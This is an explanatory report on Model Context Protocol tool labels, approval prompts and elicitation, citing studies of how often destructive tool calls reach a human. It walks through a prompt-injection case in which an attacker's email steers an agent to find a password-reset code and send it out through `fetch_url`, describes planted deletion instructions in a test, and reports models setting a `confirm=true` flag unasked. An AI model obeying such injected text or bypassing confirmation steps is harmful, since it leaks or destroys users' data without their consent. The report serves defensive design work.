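The attack works because a language model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in an email or web page. Suppose a user has installed one server with a `search_emails` tool and another with a `fetch_url` tool, which retrieves web pages. The user asks for a summary of emails about a trip to Lisbon.

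1. The agent searches for "Lisbon". One result is an attacker's email, which instructs the agent to find a password-reset code and put it in the address of a page on the attacker's website.
2. The agent follows the instruction and searches for "password reset". It finds a code.
3. The agent calls `fetch_url` with the attacker's address and the code. The attacker's website records the address it receives, so the attacker now has the code.

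A read-only label would be accurate for both tools, because neither changes the user's emails or the web page. The label covers only changes to data, and a leak copies data without changing it. Codex's default rule would run all three calls without asking for approval. VS Code's Local harness would too, though it might ask about the web page's content after the code had leaked.

Either tool alone would be much safer. Without `fetch_url`, the agent would have no tool for sending the code to the attacker. Without `search_emails`, a malicious web page could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't search the mailbox for a code.

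A blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describes a similar demonstration, in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The maintainers conclude that the risk belongs to the session, meaning one conversation between the user and the agent, because users often combine tools from several servers. The protocol itself no longer has sessions, so the client must track which tools the agent has used.

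#### What the open-world label can add

The table shows how the two tools fit Willison's list and which MCP label comes closest to covering each capability.

| Capability | `search_emails` | `fetch_url` | Closest MCP label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Yes | No | None |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Yes | Yes | `openWorldHint` |
| A way to send data out | No | Yes | `openWorldHint` |

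As Dumbris points out, `openWorldHint` combines two risks, reading untrusted text and sending data out. The maintainers suggest that a client could still use it to detect when a session mixes closed-world data tools with open-world communication tools. For example, the client could ask for approval before any open-world call that follows a closed-world one.

Whether this rule stops the email attack depends on how the developer labels `search_emails`. OpenAI's directory rules allow a closed-world label for a tool confined to a private account. With that label, the client would ask for approval before calling `fetch_url`. But it would not check the attacker's email for prompt injections if it checks only open-world results. With an open-world label, the client would check the email but might not ask for approval before the leak, because no closed-world tool had run.

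The rule would also cause needless prompts. A unit converter has no private data, but because it is closed-world, using it before looking up the weather would trigger a prompt.

In a March 2026 discussion, MCP contributors proposed separate labels for these risks. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that access sensitive data, and `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out. A third label, `reversibleHint`, would distinguish moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently.

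### Labels that follow the data

A label on `search_emails` has to cover every result, whether it is a newsletter or a payslip. SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let the server label each result instead. According to SamMorrowDrums, these labels would show whether the data is sensitive or private, whether it comes from the open world, who supplied it, and whether the server has detected signs of malicious activity. Each email returned by a search could have its own labels.

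The proposal also has rules for carrying labels forward. In Dumbris's summary, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false warning stays true once any result has set it, and the record of sources keeps growing. The table applies these rules to the Lisbon example, with illustrative sensitivity levels.

| Event | Sensitivity so far | Untrusted content so far | What a cautious client could do |
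|---|---|---|---|
| The first search returns travel emails | Moderate | Yes | Continue |
| The second search returns a reset code | High | Yes | Continue, but restrict outgoing calls |
| The agent proposes `fetch_url` | High | Yes | Ask the user or block the call |

Before a session sends something out, the client only needs to check whether both private data and untrusted text have entered it, not whether the attacker's email caused the web request.

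The drawback is that the restrictions never relax during a session. After an agent has read a sensitive email and an untrusted one, the client would ask the user to approve every later web request, including harmless ones. The user could start a new session for web research, but many tasks need both email and the web.

These labels require less trust in the server than `readOnlyHint` does. In the Lisbon example, the attacker controls an email, not the email server, so the server's operator has no reason to hide that the message came from outside. A false warning only causes extra prompts. Missing labels are the bigger problem. If the client treats unlabelled results as harmless, it may allow a leak. If it treats them as both private and untrusted, it will restrict almost every session until most servers adopt the labels.

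The developer kapil8811 implements the rules in an experimental Python toolkit (*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*) and tests it with a sample clinic server and a scenario in which several agents could leak data. The developer wrote both examples, so they aren't evidence of how well the rules would stop real attacks.

### Five questions for a new label

SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of labels to help organisations govern tools and to improve user interfaces. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft because it wasn't clear "how a client would behave differently" with the labels. An administrator might still find a label useful in an audit, even if it didn't change what the client does.

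The Model Context Protocol maintainers turned that objection into the first of five questions for judging any proposed label:

1. What client behaviour does it make possible?
2. Does the client have to trust it for it to be useful?
3. Could `_meta`, the existing field for custom data, do the job?
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint that informs a decision, or a contract that something must enforce?

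SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 do quite differently on these questions.

| Question | A read-only label for one call (SEP-1862) | A private-data label on a result (SEP-1913) |
|---|---|---|
| Client behaviour | Skip a prompt | Ask before later calls that send data out |
| Need for trust | High | Lower, because a false warning only adds prompts |
| Could `_meta` work? | Only with clients that recognise the custom field | Only with clients that recognise the custom field |
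| Combinations | No help | Helps |
| Hint or contract | Close to a contract if it removes a prompt | A hint, if network controls also limit leaks |

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists all three proposals (SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984) as drafts, which means each has a sponsor but isn't part of the standard. The protocol's July 2026 revision kept the original four labels.

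The charter established the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which Morrow and Reichel lead. The group can recommend changes but can't make them. The group's open questions include whether MCP should have labels on results, and whether it needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

### Two labels for web pages

*WebMCP*, a browser proposal that isn't an official web standard, already has a separate label for untrusted content. The draft, from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser, much as an MCP server does. It defines two labels. `readOnlyHint` means the tool only reads data, and `untrustedContentHint` means the tool's output includes data its developer doesn't trust.

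Suppose an online shop has a `get_reviews` tool. Strangers wrote the reviews, and any of them could contain a prompt injection, but an MCP developer might call the tool closed-world because the reviews are in the shop's own database. `untrustedContentHint` covers this case directly, and it would suit `search_emails` for the same reason.

Both labels default to false. This is cautious for `readOnlyHint`, because an unlabelled tool might make changes, but less cautious for `untrustedContentHint`, because a developer who forgets the label gives the agent no warning. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises people who build agents to mark off output flagged as untrusted, so the model can tell it apart from instructions. It also says agents should never blindly follow commands in any WebMCP output, which helps when the label is missing.

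Chrome for Developers (2026), a guide last updated in September, tells website developers to set `consequentialHint` for significant or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the browser can ask for confirmation. This label is closer to what users care about than MCP's destructive label, since a payment can be significant without destroying any data. The guide also warns that a read-only tool can reveal private information, such as a list of the user's favourite products.

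People visit many websites without deciding to trust them, so a client has even less reason to believe a web page's labels than an installed server's. The program agent-browser, which lets agents use web pages, treats these labels as untrusted and doesn't let them override the client's confirmation policy.

The labels may still change. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group developing WebMCP agreed in August to add a label for debugging tools. The group was still waiting for W3C's architecture and privacy reviewers to respond.

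### A payment that times out

MCP's idempotent label is meant to help a client decide whether to retry a call. Trofimov and Novikov show its limits using the example of an agent that pays an invoice and loses the connection before receiving a reply. The agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and every option has a drawback.

| The client's next step | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
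|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The invoice is paid twice | The invoice is paid once |
| Continue as if it had paid | No problem | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Request a refund | The payment is reversed | The user may get a refund for a payment that never happened |
| Wait | The client still has no confirmation | The client still has no confirmation |

Suppose the payment tool takes only a payee and an amount. The user might want to make two identical payments, so the service can't safely treat the second as a retry of the first. An honest developer would therefore set `idempotentHint` to false. That warns the client not to retry, but doesn't help it find out whether the first payment worked.

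A status check would let the client ask the service what happened. An idempotency key, which is a unique code for one intended payment, would make it safe to send the payment again because the service pays only once even if it receives the same code twice. MCP's label provides neither of these. A developer can add a key to the tool's input schema and then truthfully label the tool idempotent, but the label doesn't identify which argument is the key.

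Even then, the label covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. If the model writes a new call with a new key after the timeout, the service will treat it as a new payment. To retry safely, the client has to save the original request and resend it unchanged.

A correct label can also mislead a client when someone else makes a change between a call and its retry. Suppose an agent renames a note to "Shopping" and gets no reply, and the user then renames it to "Groceries". If the client retries because the tool is labelled idempotent, it will undo the user's change. The label is still correct, because renaming a note to the same title twice in a row has the same effect as doing it once.

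MCP's November 2025 revision added experimental "tasks", which give the client a reference number for checking on a call's progress. This helps if the connection drops later, but not if the client loses the reply containing the number. Cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

Trofimov and Novikov also describe a failure in which every call succeeds. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It then cancels the hotel because the total is too high, but the flight is non-refundable. Each purchase would have looked reasonable in its own approval prompt, and neither tool's labels could have shown that the total was over budget.

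### Are coarse labels good enough?

The best argument for the Model Context Protocol's four labels is that developers will use them. A developer can fill in four true-or-false fields in a minute, without designing a payment protocol or tracking data through a session. The protocol's maintainers deliberately kept the set small. They moved a proposed label for long-running tasks to another part of the tool definition because it didn't describe the tool's behaviour.

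Experience so far partly supports this argument. More than half of the remote tools outside the largest publisher's catalogue have at least one label, while model and human ratings often differed when Li and colleagues used a five-level risk scale. New labels also face a problem that Dumbris describes with the existing ones. Server developers don't add labels that clients ignore, and client developers don't build features around labels that few servers have.

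But a label that is easy to adopt still has to describe the relevant risk. The Lisbon attack would work even if every developer set `readOnlyHint` correctly. Labels showing whether a tool can access private data and whether it can send data out would address the attack more directly, and each could also be a true-or-false field. The argument for simplicity is therefore a weak reason to stop at four labels, though it is a good reason to reject a long list of new ones.

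Developers can often fix a tool like `manage_files` by splitting it into separate tools, with no change to MCP. Retrying a call safely requires a key or a status check, which a true-or-false label can't provide. A client could also start to limit leaks before any proposal is adopted by letting users mark their email and notes servers as private. It would then ask for approval before an agent that has used one of those servers sends anything to the web.

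## How often labels lead to a human decision

A rule that asks for approval before an agent sends data out works only in a client that has an approval step. Likewise, a label that marks a tool as destructive can't stop a call by itself. The client has to read the label and show a prompt, and the user has to pay attention to it.

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured how often default settings let a person decide before a destructive call runs. They looked for either an approval prompt from the client or an elicitation question from the server. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is a broader definition than MCP's.

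### What servers do before a destructive call

Yao and colleagues began with 17,554 repositories from the official registry, all written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They selected the 200 with the most GitHub stars and a random 800 of the others, and read the code without running it.

A rule-based program, which they call the extractor, found 16,711 tools in this code. It flagged a tool as possibly destructive if any of these applied:

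- its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send" and didn't start with a reading verb such as "get";
- it had a destructive label and no read-only label;
- its description warned that the action was permanent;
- its code asked for confirmation.

The researchers sampled 366 flagged tools. Two language models from different companies read each tool's code, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the tools as destructive and sorted them into five tiers based on what the server does before acting. The table applies the tiers to the `delete_note` tool from earlier sections. The percentages are estimates for all destructive tools, including those the extractor missed.

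| Tier | What the server does when it receives a `delete_note` call | Share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Deletes the note; the tool has no destructive label | 70% (43–88%) |
| T1 | Deletes the note; the tool has a destructive label | 20% (6–44%) |
| T2 | Deletes the note if the model sets a flag such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% (4–16%) |
| T3 | Asks the user through elicitation, but deletes the note anyway if the client can't show the question | 0.2% |
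| T4 | Deletes the note only if a person has agreed | 0.5% |

The study's main result for servers, which combines the first two tiers, is that 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82–95%) have no confirmation step on the server. The flag in tier T2 adds little, because the model can set it without anyone confirming the action. In 135 of 160 test runs where the user had asked for a deletion, one model set the flag on its first call, before the server had requested it.

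Human checks largely supported the models' classifications. Two annotators who couldn't see the models' answers put 58 of 60 tools in the same tier. The annotators were somewhat more lenient about what counts as destructive, and Yao and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the tools the models called destructive wouldn't meet the annotators' standard for that label.

#### What the extractor missed

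The researchers checked how many destructive tools the extractor had missed by choosing 40 of the 1,000 repositories at random and having the models list every tool in them. Of 1,519 tools, 319 were destructive. The extractor had flagged 54 of these, so it missed 83%. It didn't detect 131 of the missed tools, often because the developer had created them through a framework or generated them from a table. It found the other 134 but didn't flag them.

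The extractor searches partly for labels and confirmation code, so it finds protected tools more easily than unprotected ones. This distorted the first results, in which 35% of flagged destructive tools had a destructive label as their only protection. The estimate fell to 20% after the researchers added the tools the extractor had missed.

The 90% estimate doesn't depend much on any one repository. Seventeen of the 40 repositories contained missed tools, and leaving out any one of those 17 gives an estimate between 87% and 91%. The split between labelled and unlabelled tools is much less certain, as the wide intervals in the table show.

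Popular servers weren't clearly safer. In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of the flagged destructive tools had neither a label nor a confirmation step, compared with 34% in the rest.

### Elicitation as a second route

Elicitation lets a server's developer ask for a human decision without relying on the client's approval policy, but the client still has to display the question. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client declares in each request whether it supports elicitation, and a server must not send a question in a form the client doesn't support. A user who sees the question can accept, decline or dismiss it.

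The specification doesn't define what a server should do when it can't ask the user. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that use elicitation by default. When the client can't show the question, 38 of these tools refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a flag that the model can set. More than three-quarters can run without an answer from a person.

Whether a server asks for approval can depend on the client. Harness' *Approvals and safety* describes a server for managing software projects that normally asks the user before every change, using a client feature called elicitation. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server blocks deletions but creates, updates and executes things without asking. Harness lists Cursor and VS Code as supporting elicitation, and Claude Desktop as not yet supporting it.

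The database company Couchbase has its server ask for confirmation only before running tools that the person who installed it has listed, according to the company's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server runs even those tools without asking. The list covers tools rather than actions, so if it includes only `delete_document_by_id`, the agent can still delete the same document with `run_sql_plus_plus_query` without confirmation.

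Some developers leave confirmation to the client on purpose. Salesforce's *Best Practices* tells developers that "well-behaved clients" run read-only tools automatically and require confirmation for destructive ones. A server for the mapping program QGIS had its own confirmation step turned off by default so that destructive tools "no longer prompt twice" (QGIS changelog, 2026). This is an improvement for people whose client already prompts. If the client has no approval step, users go from one prompt to none, or still see none if the client can't show elicitation questions either.

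The server can't tell these clients apart, because MCP gives a client no way to report that a person has already approved a call. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so. A cautious server could then refuse a call only when nobody had been asked to approve it.

### What clients do by default

The other half of the study covers 41 popular open-source clients. Of these, 25 are applications that people use directly, and 16 are toolkits for developers who build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each client handles an ordinary MCP call in a new installation. A second agent from a different company repeated the work for 20 of the clients, and its results matched the first agent's every time.

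| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| The client prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| The client decides from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| The client has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

Codex uses labels to decide when to ask for approval, and Qwen Code uses a language model. In the other 39 clients, a destructive label changed nothing. The clients that prompt would have done so without the label, and those without an approval step ignored it. Labeling `delete_note` destructive therefore won't make most clients in this group ask for approval.

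Most of the toolkits at least make approval possible. Seven have a dedicated approval option, which is off by default, and five have a general hook that lets a developer add a check before each call. Security features are often optional in finished products too. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) examined 40 coding agents and found that about half of the confirmed security mechanisms were opt-in.

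#### The maintainers' account of how clients use labels

These results can be consistent with the Model Context Protocol maintainers' statement, in a March 2026 post, that driving approval prompts was the most common use of labels. The maintainers ranked the uses but didn't say how many clients use labels. Driving prompts could rank first even if only a few clients did it, because other uses had little adoption. According to the same post, no client showed labels in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

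The figure of 39 clients concerns the destructive label, whereas the maintainers were also considering the read-only label, which VS Code's older system uses to skip prompts. Yao and colleagues count VS Code among the seven clients that prompt, and note this exemption. They also count every client equally, regardless of how many users it has. If the few clients that use labels are very popular, labels could affect a large share of all prompts.

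#### A larger count of client applications

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers many more clients in less detail. The researchers collected 1,723 open-source applications from GitHub, each with at least 10 stars, and used a language model to look for three kinds of control in the code. The model's answers were 96.5% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications.

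Of the 1,714 applications the researchers could classify, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. A list for turning servers or tools on and off was much more common, at 77.2%. With such a list, a user can disable `delete_note` in advance, but once the tool is on, the agent can call it without asking. One in five applications had neither control.

The 37.2% figure measures something different from the 32% in the smaller study, where eight of 25 applications prompt or decide from labels. Majeed and colleagues recorded whether an approval step exists in the code, while Yao and colleagues recorded whether an ordinary call reaches one by default. For example, Majeed and colleagues describe the chat application 5ire as asking before each call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The setting may be off by default, or the application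 may have changed between the two studies. Either way, 37.2% probably overstates the share of these applications that ask a new user for approval.

### Combining servers and clients

Whether anyone asks the user depends on the particular server and client, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each client. They weighted the tools to represent all the flagged tools in the registry. For the 25 applications, the pairs divide as follows:

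- In 60.7%, the call runs with no enforced approval.
- In 31.9%, the client prompts the user.
- In 3.9%, Qwen Code's language model decides.
- In 2.9%, the server asks the user, through elicitation or another channel such as a web page.
- In 0.4%, the server refuses because it can't ask.

Whether a human is asked for approval depends almost entirely on the client's default. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and the servers' own precautions reduce the unapproved share by only about three percentage points from that level. Including the toolkits brings the unapproved share to 74.9%, and adding the tools that the extractor missed raises it to 77.3%.

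The results depend heavily on which clients are included. The researchers also classified seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, from their documentation. Adding these lowers the share of unapproved pairs for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%, so the seven contribute almost none. The 60.7% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many users lack protection or how many deletions run without approval. It also describes default settings, which users and administrators can change to require more or fewer approvals.

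The researchers confirmed part of this by running software. They connected several models to a test server through four toolkits, with no approval step, and planted text that told the agent to delete something the user wanted to keep. Where a destructive label was the only protection, all 180 deletions the models attempted succeeded. This doesn't show how often such attacks work, since one of the five models never attempted the deletion.

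#### Three ways to close the gap

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if all servers or all clients behaved differently. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column covers flagged tools that were not destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
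| Every client shows elicitation questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every client prompts unless a label marks the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool requires a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better client support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers use it. If servers required the user to answer a question before every call to a destructive tool, none of these calls would run unapproved, but most would fail because few clients can show the question. Some would fail even after the user had approved them in the client, because the server has no record of that approval.

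In the third row, every client applies MCP's cautious default, which removes more than nine-tenths of the unapproved pairs. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their developers labelled as safe and that have no confirmation step of their own. Some of these labels may be correct under MCP's narrower definition.

The 5.4% figure covers only flagged tools. Adding the tools the extractor missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients. An increase is expected because the extractor tends to overlook tools with harmless-sounding names and reassuring labels. The true figure could be even higher, because the researchers had to assume that tools the extractor never detected had no labels and would therefore trigger a prompt.

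All these calculations assume honest servers, so the remainder would grow if dishonest developers adapted their labels to the rule.

### Prompts that nobody reads

A drawback of the third row is that clients would ask about harmless flagged tools more than twice as often. Yao and colleagues measure whether a prompt appears but not whether anyone reads it, and other evidence suggests that many people don't read these prompts.

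Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that rate alone proves little. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do reject other kinds of request. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off at least some prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

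Two smaller sources have similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the prompt what the script contains.

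Inattention could cancel out the benefit of a safer default. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The next table combines those rates with the pairs from the previous calculation, assuming that every pair is equally likely to produce a dangerous call.

| Client defaults | Pairs in which the user is asked | Dangerous calls the user stops when asked | Dangerous calls stopped overall |
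|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 34.8% | 13.6% | 4.7% |
| Prompt unless labelled safe, same attention | 93.9% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Prompt unless labelled safe, tired users | 93.9% | 5% | 4.7% |

If people stayed as attentive as they are now, the new default would nearly triple the share of dangerous calls that a person stops, but the gain would disappear if the extra prompts tired them as much as a long session tired the testers. The testers reviewed shell commands in a study, so the rates for MCP tools could be quite different. Halving the number of unapproved calls also doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

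### What the trade-off means for each position

Labels from trusted servers account for little of the fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, since a client that prompted for every tool would do even better. The benefit of acting on the labels is that users see fewer prompts. For every 100 harmless flagged tools, this would remove about 17 prompts, but for every 100 destructive ones, about five would run unapproved. The saved prompts are not worth it if those five tools can do serious damage. The comparison understates the benefit of labels, though, because it leaves out most ordinary reads, where a read-only label should save the most prompts.

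Ignoring labels from untrusted servers would close the remaining gap, but users would face those 17 prompts and many more for ordinary reads. Yao and colleagues mention a compromise in which clients skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only. A destructive tool wrongly labelled non-destructive would then still need approval, but so would `create_note`.

A client that classifies tools itself might reduce the 82.6% figure without relying on labels. The study doesn't show how well this would work, because the researchers put Qwen Code's pairs in a separate category and didn't test its decisions. The extractor's 83% miss rate overstates how often simple rules would fail in a client, because a client receives the complete tool list from the server and wouldn't overlook tools that are hard to find in the code. But of the 188 destructive tools the extractor did find in the 40 repositories,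 it still failed to flag 134 (71%).

If clients prompt by default, a registry's reviewers can concentrate on labels that remove prompts, because a missing label only slows the user down. But a registry can't add an approval step to a client that lacks one, and correcting a destructive label would have had no effect in 39 of the 41 clients. An administrator can choose a client that prompts, switch on approval in one that has the option, or disable `delete_note` for everyone who doesn't need it.

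Enforced limits look more attractive when prompts are missing or users approve them without reading. But a limit can be too strict, like the one in the table's last row, which blocks wanted deletions as well as unwanted ones. Yao and colleagues looked only for human decisions and didn't record what each server's password allowed. Some of the unapproved pairs may therefore be less dangerous than they appear, if the people who installed those servers gave them restricted access.
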